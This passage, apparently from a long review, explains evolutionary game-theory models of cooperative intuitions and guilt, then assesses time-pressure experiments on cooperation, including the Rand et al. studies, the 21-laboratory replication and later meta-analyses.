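These figures are for a fairly steep step. In groups of twelve, constant defectors took over if Otsubo and colleagues left out the partial exploiters. A group made up only of partial exploiters stops just short of the effort it needs, so adding a single unconditional cooperator lets it succeed. That cooperator's share of the benefit can be worth more than their contribution. If too many people cooperate unconditionally, exploiting them gives a higher payoff, so the two types settle into a stable mixture in which neither does better than the other. But the simulation included only these four strategies, and another might upset the balance.

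### The unknown mix of players

A tournament can show which strategy does best against the opponents chosen for it. When those opponents come from a software library, the mix depends on which strategies researchers have thought of and programmed, and there is no reason to expect the same proportions in a real society. Glynatsi and Knight found that two of the fifteen best strategies in their tournaments with random endings were the same strategy under different names. Several others were variants by one contributor.

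Small differences in those proportions can reverse the ranking. Suppose people play ten-round matches in a crowd where a share *c* cooperate unconditionally, a share *t* play tit for tat and a share *d* always defect. Tit for tat earns 30*c* + 30*t* + 9*d* on average, and constant defection earns 50*c* + 14*t* + 10*d*. Defection earns more if 20*c* + *d* > 16*t*. With 30% unconditional cooperators, 50% tit-for-tat players and 20% defectors, tit for tat earns 25.8 points and defection earns 24. If the first two shares are swapped, tit for tat still earns 25.8 but defection earns 31.2.

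The two crowds look almost the same from outside. In both, 80% cooperate at first and 20% defect, and a tit-for-tat player who meets a cooperator behaves exactly like an unconditional cooperator. An observer could tell them apart only by seeing how each responds to a defection, which may rarely happen in a group that gets along well. So even an accurate record of how often people cooperate would not be enough to identify the strategy that scores best among them.

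## Evolutionary models of gut reactions

People don't work out their neighbours' strategies before deciding whether to help someone move a sofa. They may not need to, if natural selection or experience has already fitted their feelings to those strategies. A feeling that leads to good replies could spread even if nobody who had it knew why it helped them. To see when this can happen, researchers build models in which players have different impulses, and the impulses that bring higher payoffs become more common.

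### Emotions that do the work of a strategy

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that natural selection can favour helping unrelated individuals who are likely to return the help, and that many human emotions evolved to regulate these exchanges. Gratitude prompts people to repay favours, and what Trivers called moralistic aggression prompts them to punish cheats. Someone with these two emotions behaves much like a tit-for-tat player.

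Guilt improves on tit for tat by ending the string of retaliations that follows an accidental defection. Suppose the player who defected feels guilty and accepts one retaliation without striking back. The defection earns that player 5 points and the partner nothing, the retaliation reverses this, and then both return to 3 points a round. Each ends up with 1 point less than if they had cooperated throughout.

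*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* gives a reason why selection might favor general feelings over a separate rule for every kind of game. In a single game, a fixed action is the simplest strategy and so has the smallest penalty for complexity. Across many games, having a separate rule for each increases that penalty, and a general concern for others may give good enough answers in all of them.

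A sense of fairness is useful in games with many equilibria. Suppose two people each demand a share of 10 units, and each gets what they demand if the demands add up to 10 or less, but otherwise both get nothing. Demands of 5 and 5 are an equilibrium, but so are 6 and 4, or 9 and 1. On Binmore's view, a shared sense of fairness lets both people expect the same equilibrium, and each then does best by going along with it. If the other person demands 5, someone who demands 6 gets nothing and someone who demands 4 gets only 4.

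An unequal arrangement can be just as stable. If two-thirds of a population demand 4 and the rest demand 6, both types average 4 units, and a newcomer who demands 5 averages 3.3. The population wastes a fifth of what it could have had. So selection might explain why people have some standard for sharing without explaining why they favour equal shares. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (O'Connor, 2019) describes a dispute among economists over whether people dislike unequal shares by nature or follow norms that their societies pass on. Most seem to accept that the dislike is at least partly innate.

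### Feelings that calculation would overrule

The emotions described so far lead people to do what would benefit them anyway. The economist Robert Frank argued that a feeling can also benefit people by committing them to actions that will look like mistakes when the time comes. He gives the example of blushing, which may expose a lie but makes someone known to blush easier to trust (Frank, 1987, *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*).

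Suppose some players feel so guilty about exploiting a cooperator that they would rather earn 3 points by cooperating than 5 by defecting. If they can recognise each other, they can pair up and earn 3 points each, even in a one-shot game. Players who don't feel this guilt have to play each other and earn 1 point each. Once a game has begun, a guilt-prone player earns 2 fewer points than they would by defecting, but their partner would not have agreed to play with someone who felt no guilt.

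This works only if people can recognise a conscience. When people are paired at random, guilt-prone players who always cooperate score lower than those who defect. Recognition may also take effort. If checking a partner takes 0.6 points off a player's score, a guilt-prone player who checks ends up with 2.4 points, so checking is worthwhile only if fewer than 80% of the population are guilt-prone. Above that share, nobody checks and cheats spread, while below it people check and cheats lose ground, so the population settles at about 80% guilt-prone people and 20% cheats.

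Anger makes threats credible, just as guilt makes promises credible. Suppose a bicycle is worth $100 and recovering it from a thief would cost its owner $150. A calculating owner would let it go, and a thief who knows this will take it. An owner known to lose their temper would pursue the thief anyway, so the thief leaves the bicycle alone. The temper costs the owner nothing as long as it deters thieves, but whenever a thief misjudges the owner and takes the bicycle, the owner spends $50 more than it is worth to get it back.

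Critics of Frank's account point out that a person could be sincerely devoted today and still defect tomorrow. A visible emotion guarantees later behaviour only if people cannot fake it or easily lose it.

### Cooperating without checking the cost

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, make only the weaker assumption that other people can tell whether someone stopped to weigh the downsides of cooperating. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper seems more dependable than one who first asks how long it is. People who deliberate also take longer to answer, and their pupils widen.

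In each round of the *envelope game*, the first player receives an envelope containing a note of how much they would earn by defecting. They choose whether to open it, and then they cooperate or defect. The second player sees both choices and either ends or continues the relationship. If they continue it, there is another round with probability δ.

Suppose cooperating earns the first player 1 point, while defecting earns 2 points with probability 0.8 and 10 points with probability 0.2. The second player gains 1 point when the first cooperates and loses 5 when the first defects. If δ is 0.8, the relationship can last five rounds on average, so steady cooperation earns the first player 5 points in total.

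If the second player leaves only after a defection, the first player does best to open every envelope and defect whenever defecting would earn 10 points, which is more than the relationship is worth. The second player then loses an average of 0.2 points a round (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5) and would do better with no partner.

Suppose that the second player also leaves if the first opens an envelope. Opening one ends the relationship, so the first player might as well defect, which earns 3.6 points on average. Leaving every envelope closed and cooperating earns 5. The first player therefore gives up the occasional 10 points, the second player gains a point in every round, and neither can do better by changing strategy.

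In general, cooperation without looking is an equilibrium if the relationship is worth at least as much as the average temptation. If people look, cooperation requires the relationship to be worth at least as much as the largest temptation. Whether people look therefore matters when large temptations are rare and a defection does serious harm.

Hoffman and colleagues show that if there is even a small chance of the first player looking, the second player does better by paying attention to whether they looked, even when that means leaving a partner who looked and then cooperated. They also simulated populations that started from random mixtures of strategies. Some settled on cooperating without looking. In others, people cooperated whether or not they looked, or the first players always defected and nearly all their partners left at once.

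The same reasoning might explain why people help strangers they will never see again. If the envelope contains the chance of meeting again, a person who never checks it can be trusted even when that chance is small. Hoffman and colleagues also describe anger as "punishing without looking".

But refusing to look can harm people outside the relationship. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that some taboos work this way, because a person who will not even consider a trade-off seems more trustworthy. They give the ban on euthanasia as an example of a policy that earns its supporters trust but leaves the rest of society worse off.

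### Paying to find out which game it is

People might also act without looking because thinking takes effort. Adam Bear and David Rand built a model on this idea in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (2016). Each encounter is a repeated game with probability *p* and a one-shot game otherwise. A player can act on intuition, which gives the same response in both cases, or make the effort to deliberate, find out which game it is, and choose accordingly. Deliberating is harder in some encounters than in others, since people are sometimes busy or in a hurry.

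A player who cooperates loses *c*, and the partner gains *b*. The table uses *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, as does *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018). In the repeated game, cooperating means playing tit for tat, and the figures are averages per round over an endless game.

| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
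|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, one-shot | 3 | −1 |
| Defect, one-shot | 4 | 0 |
| Cooperate, repeated | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, repeated | 0 | 0 |

Suppose three-quarters of encounters are repeated, so *p* = 0.75, and everyone else cooperates by intuition. A player who switches to intuitive defection saves 1 point in a quarter of encounters and loses 3 points in the rest. The average loss of 2.25 exceeds the average gain of 0.25, so the player should not switch. In general, intuitive cooperation can hold if *p*(*b* − *c*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which simplifies to *p* > *c*/*b*, or *p* > 0.25 in this example.

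The same threshold applies to someone who has thought carefully and still doesn't know whether a stranger will return. A person who mistakes a lasting partner for a passing stranger loses 3 points, while one who makes the opposite mistake loses 1. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) used this kind of reasoning to explain generosity in one-shot encounters as a by-product of reciprocity under uncertainty.

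Deliberating helps an intuitive cooperator only if the game turns out to be one-shot, because the player can then defect and save *c*. It is therefore worth at most (1 − *p*)*c*, or 0.25 points in this example. Bear and Rand assumed that every cost of deliberation between zero and some maximum is equally likely. If that maximum is 1 point, players deliberate in a quarter of their encounters. They cooperate in every repeated game and in three-quarters of the one-shot games.

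Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, give the same two formulas and explain why *p* > *c*/*b* is not enough for selection to favour cooperation. Defecting by intuition and never deliberating is an equilibrium at every value of *p*, since cooperating with people who always defect brings no benefit. When intuitive cooperation is also an equilibrium, Bear and colleagues ask which strategy would earn more if each made up half the population. With these payoffs, intuitive cooperation earns more once *p* is above about 0.3.

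Bear and Rand found that selection leads to one of two types: people who defect by intuition and never deliberate, or people who cooperate by intuition but defect when they deliberate and discover that the game is one-shot. Selection never produced people who were selfish by intuition and cooperated after reflection.

The ability to deliberate creates a small social dilemma in the cooperative population. If nobody could deliberate, everyone would earn 3 points per encounter, and a single player who gained the ability would earn about 0.03 points more. But if everyone has it and uses it whenever it benefits them, the average falls to 2.78, because people often meet a partner who has realized that the game is one-shot.

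### Other kinds of thinking

Jagau and van Veelen (2017), in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation*, showed that this result depends on assuming that all costs of deliberation are equally likely. Under other distributions, people can also evolve to defect by intuition but cooperate when they deliberate and find that the game is repeated.

For such people, deliberating is worthwhile only if the partner deliberates too, since otherwise the partner defects. Suppose *p* is 0.2, and everyone deliberates when it costs less than 0.5 points. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of partners deliberate, so deliberating is worth 0.2 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.3 points. People will therefore deliberate only when it costs less than 0.3. Fewer partners then deliberate, which lowers the value of deliberating to 0.18, and so on until nobody deliberates.

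Now suppose that deliberating loses a person 0.1 points nine times out of ten and 0.9 points otherwise. If everyone deliberates when the loss is small, the benefit of deliberating is 0.54 points, so people continue to deliberate only when the loss is small. When they are too busy to deliberate, they should defect, because cooperating blindly would lose them 0.8 points on average in one-shot games and gain them only 0.54 in repeated ones. Their gut reaction is therefore to defect, and they cooperate only after deliberating.

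This example with only two levels of effort is artificial, but according to the Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam* (2016), hump-shaped distributions such as the normal distribution can have the same effect. Mosleh and Rand accept this. Which instinct evolves can therefore depend on how the effort of thinking varies in everyday life, and the models assume that distribution rather than measure it.

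Jagau and van Veelen also let players adapt during a repeated game. In some equilibria, players didn't deliberate at all and waited to see whether the partner came back. They also let players see whether a partner was deliberating, and some then chose not to deliberate, as in the envelope game.

Bear and colleagues also considered players who misidentify the game one time in ten when they deliberate. At *p* = 0.75, an intuitive cooperator who deliberates gains 0.25 × 0.9 × 1 points by defecting in one-shot games and loses 0.75 × 0.1 × 3 points by mistakenly defecting in repeated ones. Both come to 0.225, so deliberating brings no net gain, even if it carries no penalty of its own. If the benefit *b* were 2 instead of 4, the mistakes would lose fewer points, and deliberating would bring a net gain of about 0.15 points. In this version of the model, larger benefits lead to more cooperation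 in one-shot games because they make players less willing to deliberate.

Intuition may also distinguish one-shot from repeated games better than the original model allows. Someone might sense from a stranger's accent or luggage that they are only passing through. Suppose such impressions are right three times out of four, *p* is 0.75, and everyone else cooperates. A player who defects whenever a partner seems to be passing through saves 0.19 points on average in one-shot games but loses 0.56 in repeated ones, so the player does better to ignore the impression and cooperate with everyone. When repeated games are less common, selection can favour people who follow their impressions, and for them deliberation can increase cooperation by correcting false suspicions.

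### Meeting one's own kind

In *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, Myrseth and Wollbrant object that Bear and Rand's model leaves no room for altruists. An altruist would cooperate in a one-shot game even after recognising it as one, and so would earn less than defectors and die out. They point to evidence that people feel empathy, reward and punish others at their own expense, and show brain activity associated with reward when they give to charity. They conclude that the model is unsuitable for deciding whether human cooperation is intuitive.

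The objection goes too far, since the model could still explain whatever part of cooperation comes from habit. Sympathy might even be how a cooperative intuition feels to the person who has it. But the objection is right that the basic model makes a strong prediction, namely that anyone who has deliberated and knows the game is one-shot will defect.

The prediction depends on people meeting at random. Mosleh and Rand simulated 100 players in a network who played only with their neighbours and mostly copied successful ones. When players had fewer neighbours, intuitive cooperation became dominant at lower values of *p*, and players deliberated less. When each player had fewer than *b*/*c* neighbours (here four), cooperation was dominant at every value of *p*. Players also became more likely to cooperate after deliberating in one-shot games. Copying creates clusters of similar players, so cooperators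 mostly meet other cooperators.

Alger and Weibull (2016), in *Morality*, prove a more general result about such clustering. Earlier work showed that selection favours people who care only about their own material payoffs if the population is very large, nobody knows anyone else's preferences, and everybody meets at random. Frank drops the assumption that preferences are hidden. Alger and Weibull keep it, but allow people to meet their own kind more often than they would by chance, because they share a place, language, religion or social background.

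Let σ be the probability that a person with a rare trait meets someone else who has it. In a population of cooperators playing the usual prisoner's dilemma, everyone earns 3 points. A rare defector earns 1 point against another defector and 5 against anyone else, for an average of 5 − 4σ. Defection can therefore spread if σ is below one half, but not if it is above.

Alger and Weibull show that selection favours the moralists from their other work, who partly consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do. If π(*x*, *y*) is the material payoff from playing *x* against *y*, a moralist maximises

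(1 − κ) · π(*x*, *y*) + κ · π(*x*, *x*),

where κ, the degree of morality, is between 0 and 1. Moralists with κ equal to σ are evolutionarily stable, and any preferences that lead to different behaviour are unstable. In the example, a moralist facing a cooperator values defecting at 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, which is the rare defector's average with κ in place of σ. Moralists ask "what if others did the same?" with just the weight that the chance of meeting their own kind deserves.

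Such people are still not altruists, but they can cooperate in a one-shot game after thinking it through, which is part of what Myrseth and Wollbrant wanted. Pure selfishness is unstable whenever σ is above zero. How far people depart from it depends on σ, which is presumably much higher in a small village than among strangers online. For siblings, an earlier model by Theodore Bergstrom corresponds to κ = 1/2.

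In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, a moralist whose κ is above one-third will cooperate even with a known defector, while someone with Trivers's moralistic aggression would defect.

### Judging how people treat others

People also form opinions of those who have never done anything to them. In models of *indirect reciprocity*, players help those whose treatment of others has earned them a good reputation. Such a model needs a strategy, which specifies when to cooperate, and a norm, which specifies who gets a good reputation. Together, the strategy and the norm are called a *moral system*.

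Strategies and norms can conflict. Suppose people cooperate with anyone who has a good reputation and defect against anyone who has a bad one, but the norm gives a bad reputation to everyone who defects. A person who rightly refuses to help a cheat then gets a bad reputation, and other people stop helping them.

In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) tested every moral system whose norms can depend on both players' reputations and choices. Combining 16 strategies with 65,536 norms gave 1,048,576 systems. For each system, they calculated how often people would cooperate and how often the system would resist other strategies in prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and snowdrift games (in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate). Players occasionally made mistakes in both acting and judging.

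A group of 1,024 systems was clearly more stable than all the others and highly cooperative. In each, people in good standing cooperate with the good and defect against the bad. Under the norm, people gain approval if and only if they act as the strategy prescribes, at least when their partners follow it too. Followers of the strategy can therefore recognise each other and reserve their help for each other. If some people who broke the rules also gained approval, they would get help too.

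Peña and colleagues then considered players who always act as they intend and whose judgements are almost never wrong. Among the systems that produced nearly full cooperation, only 256 were stable in every game. All of them require people in bad standing to make amends by cooperating. When two people in bad standing meet and both cooperate, with the usual points, they earn 3 points each, return to good standing, and earn 3 more in the next round. If one defects, that player earns 5 points but stays in bad standing, and in the next round has to cooperate while the partner defects, for a total of 5 instead of 6. Cooperating earns more because 2R > T + S, the same condition as before, which here gives players a reason for something like guilt.

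The same 256 systems condemn people who are kind to the undeserving. Without that rule, unconditional cooperators could spread in some stag hunts.

Everyone in this model agrees about each person's standing, because one observer judges each encounter and the whole community accepts the verdict, whereas real people gossip and disagree. Peña and colleagues also kept the norm fixed while strategies competed, so their result shows which norms can protect cooperation once a society has them, but not how a society would come to adopt one.

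### From behaviour to feelings

Selection acts on what people do, and many different feelings can lead to the same action. O'Connor therefore argues that a model of how helpful behaviour could evolve does not show which psychological trait produced it. An impulse to help a stranger might save effort or earn trust, or it might come from fear of guilt or concern for what would happen if nobody helped.

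The envelope game predicts that people will trust quick cooperators more than slow ones, whereas they would have no particular reason to do so if people cooperated quickly only to save effort. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants read about someone returning a lost wallet and judged that person more favourably if they had not hesitated. This supports the envelope game, although the participants were judging a character in a story, not risking money on a real partner.

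The models also don't show whether an impulse is inherited or learned. Mosleh and Rand's copying rule can represent children inheriting a strategy or adults imitating successful neighbours. O'Connor thinks guilt involves both biology and culture. Sociopaths seem to lack the normal capacity for it, which suggests a biological component, but what people feel guilty about varies greatly between societies.

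Whether human intuitions are equilibrium strategies also depends on facts that the models assume. If the benefit of cooperating were 1.25 instead of 4, for example, intuitive cooperation could be an equilibrium only if more than four-fifths of encounters were repeated, instead of more than a quarter. Even above that threshold, Bear and Rand's model would also allow a population of instinctive defectors.

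## Experiments that hurry or slow a decision

Models can show when a cooperative instinct would benefit the individual, but not whether people have one. Psychologists and economists have investigated this in many experiments by giving some players almost no time to think, making others wait, and comparing their choices. These experiments mostly test the *social heuristics hypothesis*, which David Rand and co-authors proposed and which Bear and Rand modelled mathematically. According to the hypothesis, intuition favours whatever usually benefits the individual in daily life, while deliberation adjusts behaviour to what benefits them in the present case.

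### What the hypothesis predicts

Defecting always benefits the individual more in a one-shot social dilemma, so deliberation should always favour it there. People whose friends and colleagues mostly cooperate usually benefit from cooperating with them, so their intuition should favour cooperation. Hurrying these people should therefore make them cooperate more. *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* (Rand and Kraft-Todd, 2014) describes three cases in which hurrying should make no difference.

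| Situation | Intuition favours | Deliberation favours | Effect of hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot dilemma, player used to cooperative people | Cooperating | Defecting | More cooperation |
| One-shot dilemma, player used to uncooperative people | Defecting | Defecting | None |
| One-shot dilemma, player who has taken part in many such experiments | No longer cooperating | Defecting | None |
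| Game in which cooperating pays the player more | Cooperating | Cooperating | None |

Hurrying people should never reduce cooperation in a one-shot dilemma, because deliberation never favours cooperation there. The rival *self-control account* predicts that hurrying does reduce cooperation. It holds that people feel a selfish impulse first and need time and willpower to overcome it.

The exceptions make the social heuristics hypothesis hard to refute. If hurrying has no effect in an experiment, defenders of the hypothesis can suggest that the participants had played too many games before or did not trust other people. The most informative results come from trusting newcomers who understood the game, and from any experiment in which hurried people cooperated less.

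### The ten-second limit

Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) reported ten studies in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*. People who decided faster tended to cooperate more, but that could have been because cooperative people decide quickly. To test whether speed causes cooperation, the researchers recruited 680 people online for a one-shot public goods game and instructed each, at random, either to decide within 10 seconds or to wait at least 10 seconds before deciding.

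They also ran a version with college students in a laboratory. Each student received $4 and played in a group of four with a multiplier of 2. Among students who kept to the time limit, those who had to decide quickly gave 15 percentage points more of their money than those who had to wait.

About half of the hurried participants took longer than 10 seconds, and the researchers left them out of the comparison. Excluding them is risky even if the researchers apply the rule honestly. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 80% of their money, the other half decide slowly and give 40%, and hurrying doesn't change how much either group gives.

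| | Told to hurry | Told to wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Those who obeyed give | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

The slow deciders miss the 10-second limit and are excluded from the first group, but they can easily wait, so they stay in the second. The remaining groups differ by 20 points even though hurrying changed nobody's choice. Random assignment is supposed to make the groups alike, but excluding people based on how they behaved afterwards can undo that.

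The usual remedy is an *intention-to-treat* analysis, which keeps everybody in the group to which they were assigned, whether or not they obeyed. *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered* (Tinghög, Andersson, Bonn and co-authors, 2013) reported five experiments with about 2,500 people in three countries. None confirmed the original finding, and the paper concluded that it was an artefact of the exclusions. In *Rand et al. reply*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2013) reanalysed their data and maintained that the effect was real and that it also appeared in a combined analysis of 15 studies and 6,910 decisions. With everyone included, neither of the two original time-pressure experiments showed a statistically significant difference alone, but the two together did.

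### Twenty-one laboratories

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the laboratory version on a much larger scale, with 3,596 participants in 21 laboratories across 12 countries. Rand advised on the design, and each laboratory registered its plans before collecting data. A timer counted down from 10 for the hurried group and up from zero for the others.

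With everyone included, hurried people gave 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2.60 points less to 1.86 points more. The same calculation on the original data gives 8.6 points more, with an interval from 1.84 less to 19 more. The original experiment was too small to estimate the effect precisely, and the replication found almost no difference between the groups.

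But when Bouwmeester and colleagues left out people who had missed their time limit, as the original researchers had done, hurried people gave 10.37 percentage points more than those told to wait. This excluded 65.9% of the hurried group, for answering too late, and only 7.5% of the other group, for answering too soon. In one French laboratory, the full hurried group gave 64.3% on average and the group told to wait gave 64.6%. But the 25 of 107 hurried people who met the limit gave 86.5%, while the other 82 gave about 57%.

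The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure* quotes Rand's published response. Rand accepted that the results raise "important questions about the existence of a causal effect" and called them ambiguous, since either a real effect or biased selection could produce them. Rand favoured a real effect, partly because the people who complied did not seem to differ from the others in measured ways. This is weak reassurance, since they may have differed in unmeasured ways, and a later reanalysis of earlier data from Rand's group did find measured differences between people who complied and people who didn't.

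The arithmetic also counts against this reading. If hurrying raised giving by about 10 points among the third of people who met the limit, it must have lowered giving by about 6 points among everyone else for the whole group to come out 0.37 points lower. It is hard to see why being told to hurry would raise giving among people who answered in 9 seconds but lower it among those who answered in 12.

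The replication does have a weakness, which is that an intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of telling people to hurry. If nobody obeyed, it would find nothing even if haste had a large effect. The instruction raised the share of people who decided within 10 seconds from 7.5% to 34.1%, or by 26.6 points. If it affected only the people it pushed under the limit, the top of the confidence interval would allow an effect of 1.86/0.266, or about 7 points, on them. That figure is probably too generous, because most people who missed the limit were still in a hurry. In all but one laboratory, the hurried group averaged between 11 and 16 seconds and the other group between 22 and 34. (In the exception, in India, both groups took more than 40 seconds.)

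### Newcomers, trust and understanding

Perhaps the effect exists only in some people. In *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014) failed several times to reproduce the original online result, and noted that it had also been fading in the data of Rand's own group. These researchers recruit on the website Mechanical Turk, where by April 2013 the typical American worker reported having played ten public goods games. Such people might have learned not to trust their habits in these experiments.

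Rand and Kraft-Todd tested for this in an experiment with 963 Americans from the same website. Each had 40 cents, and the researchers doubled the pot for some groups and multiplied it by six for others.

Doubling the pot preserves the usual dilemma, but with a multiplier of six, a player gets back a cent and a half for each cent given, so giving everything is best for both the player and the group. Only 7.2% of participants broke the time limit, and Rand and Kraft-Todd kept them in the analysis. They excluded people who misunderstood the payoffs, but including those people gave similar results.

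In the dilemma, hurried players gave an estimated 1.5 cents less overall, which was not a significant difference. Among newcomers who trusted the people in their daily lives more than most participants did, hurried players gave 11.7 cents more. The hypothesis predicts an effect in this group, but the group was very small. Newcomers made up only 15% of the sample, or about 60 of the 395 people in this analysis, before the researchers divided them by trust.

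When players earned more by giving, hurrying them had no effect, as the hypothesis predicts. This rules out the idea that people give less in any game when they have longer to think. It is weaker evidence about cooperative instincts, because players gave an average of about 37 of their 40 cents, which hurrying could hardly have raised.

Later results do not support the idea that experience hides the effect. Among the 2,000 participants in Bouwmeester and colleagues' study who had never played anything similar, hurried people gave 2.19 points less than unhurried people. Capraro and Cococcioni (2015) tested people in a setting where cooperation is generally uncommon. Hurrying had no effect on newcomers, which fits the hypothesis, since they would have had no cooperative habits to rely on. But experienced players cooperated more than newcomers when hurried, whereas under the hypothesis, experience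 with one-shot games should weaken cooperative habits.

Misunderstanding could also hide an effect. Someone who wrongly believes that giving earns them more money will give after any amount of thought, so deliberation cannot make that person more selfish. When Bouwmeester and colleagues looked only at the 2,304 participants who correctly answered questions about the payoffs, hurried people gave 0.64 points less.

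### Pooling the experiments

Besides setting time limits, experimenters discourage deliberation by imposing *cognitive load*. For example, they ask one group to remember a seven-digit number while deciding, and a comparison group to remember only three digits. Others tire people with a demanding task beforehand, or ask them to write about a time when following their intuition turned out well. A few tell people to rely on emotion instead of reason.

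In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, Rand (2016) combined 67 studies of all these kinds, with 17,647 participants. Rand separated "pure" cooperation, which costs the player money overall, from "strategic" cooperation, which can pay because it affects what happens later. Promoting intuition raised pure cooperation by 17.3% in relative terms, or about 6 percentage points, and made no significant difference to strategic cooperation. The 17.3% figure excludes people who did not comply. According to Bouwmeester and colleagues, the effect of time pressure in an early version of the analysis was 4.3 percentage points among those who complied and 1.3 among all participants.

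The results also seem to have depended on who ran the experiments. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) counted 27 studies of time limits in Rand's meta-analysis, 12 of them by groups unconnected to Rand's. None of those 12 had found that time pressure increases cooperation. Isler, Maule and Starmer then found the effect themselves and believed theirs was the first independent evidence for it.

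A 2020 meta-analysis of 82 experiments analyzed all 29,315 participants in their randomly assigned groups. Rand (2019), in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, had already responded to a draft of it with a separate analysis of 91 experiments. The table shows the increase in cooperation, in percentage points, when experimenters promoted intuition. Each *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if intuition had no effect.

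| | 82 experiments (2020) | Rand's 91 experiments (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| All methods | 2.19 (*p* = 0.005) | 3.1 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Without instructions to rely on emotion | 1.0 (*p* = 0.076) | 1.6 (*p* = 0.009) |

Both analyses found that instructions to rely on emotion had much larger effects than the other methods. In the 2020 analysis, only six of the 82 experiments used such instructions, and their effect was about 15 points larger than that of time pressure. Excluding those six experiments removed most of the unexplained variation between experiments.

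The effects of such instructions are weak evidence for the social heuristics hypothesis. A person told to follow their emotions while deciding whether to share money may think of sympathy, or may guess that the experimenter hopes for generosity, and neither has much to do with habits from daily life. If the hypothesis were right, setting a time limit or giving people a number to remember should also make them more generous, since both make people rely on their habits.

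Rand concluded that the evidence still supports the hypothesis because 1.6 points is significantly above zero, while the 2020 team concluded that there was no compelling evidence for it because 1.0 is not significantly above zero. The two estimates are so close that this disagreement matters less than it seems. Contributions have a standard deviation of about 40 points, so an experimenter would need about 50,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect. Almost every experiment in this literature has been far too small to detect an effect of this size reliably, and any significant effect reported from one is probably an overestimate.

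Rand blames the weak results on participants who ignored the instructions or misunderstood the game, and recommends designs that avoid both problems. This is sensible advice, but there is little sign that it would uncover a larger effect. In the 2020 data, effects were not noticeably larger in experiments with better compliance.

### Giving when there is nothing to gain

Similar experiments have used the *dictator game*, in which one person divides a sum of money and the recipient has no say. This is simpler in one way, because the giver doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do. But it isn't a social dilemma, because a gift only moves money from one person to another.

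A meta-analysis of 60 experiments on dictator games and charitable donations, with 12,574 participants, found that promoting intuition had an average effect on giving of almost exactly zero. It reduced giving in 57% of the experiments and increased it in the rest. The effect was statistically significant in 13 experiments, eight in the selfish direction and five in the generous one. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 60, so the experiments may really differ, although journals' preference for significant results could also explain the surplus. An earlier analysis had found that intuition makes women, but not men, more generous, but the larger data set did not confirm this.

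Kvarven, Strømland and Torsvik (2025), in *Estimating Heterogeneity in Intuitive Prosociality*, looked for such differences by running a dictator game under time pressure with a representative sample of 1,390 Norwegians. They also randomly assigned how much experience with economic games each person got. This is better than asking people about past experience, because experienced volunteers may differ from newcomers in other ways. Experience did not change the effect of time pressure.

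Kvarven and colleagues then divided the sample in many ways and tested the effect in each part. If time pressure affects no one, the *p*-values from such tests should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 5% below the usual threshold of 0.05. Their results fit this pattern. They conclude that the apparent link between intuition and generosity is probably a collection of false positives, not a real effect confined to certain people. But their experiment concerned giving, and a habit of returning favours might show up more in a game where others can give too.

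*The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2019) reviews experiments on cooperation, altruism, honesty, reciprocity and moral judgement. Capraro proposes that intuition favours self-preservation. On this view, people intuitively avoid being harmed, dislike having less than others, and avoid harming others, especially when they could put themselves at risk by doing so.

In a prisoner's dilemma, these tendencies can conflict. Players may want to defect for fear of getting 0 points while the other player gets 5, but also want to cooperate because they are reluctant to harm the other player. Capraro's proposal could therefore explain why hurrying has no consistent effect on cooperation, but it doesn't clearly predict behaviour in a new game unless one knows which tendency is stronger.

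### When hurried people give less

The best evidence for selfish instincts comes from *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (Isler, Gächter and colleagues, 2021). Isler, Maule and Starmer, who all worked on that paper, had found the opposite effect three years earlier.

The two experiments had a total of 3,653 participants and used two versions of a four-player public goods game. In the *provision* version, each player has 10 tokens and decides how many to put into the pot. In the *maintenance* version, the pot starts with 40 tokens and each player decides how many to take out, up to 10. Leaving a token in the pot has the same consequences as putting one in, so the two versions have the same payoffs and the same equilibrium.

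In the first experiment, 93.6% of the hurried players met the 10-second limit. They contributed 6.31 tokens on average, not significantly different from the 6.43 contributed by those who had to wait. Isler and colleagues suspected that 10 seconds left enough time to think, so they cut the limit to 5 seconds in the second experiment. Hurried players then contributed 6.20 tokens and the others 6.50. This difference was just significant (*p* = 0.043).

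Nearly all of the difference between hurried players and the others came from the maintenance version, where hurried players left about 5.8 tokens in the pot and the others left about 6.4. In the provision version, both groups gave about 6.6. An exploratory analysis of the provision version gave some support to the social heuristics hypothesis, since 4.8% of players who waited gave nothing, compared with 0.8% of those in a hurry. With about 400 people in each group, that is roughly 19 free-riders against 3.

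Haste might also have lowered the average by making people careless. If a fifth of hurried players had picked a number at random, averaging 5 tokens, and the rest had given 6.5 as usual, the average would have been 6.2. But the same carelessness should have lowered giving in the provision version, and giving there did not change. Isler and colleagues also found no clear evidence of random mistakes.

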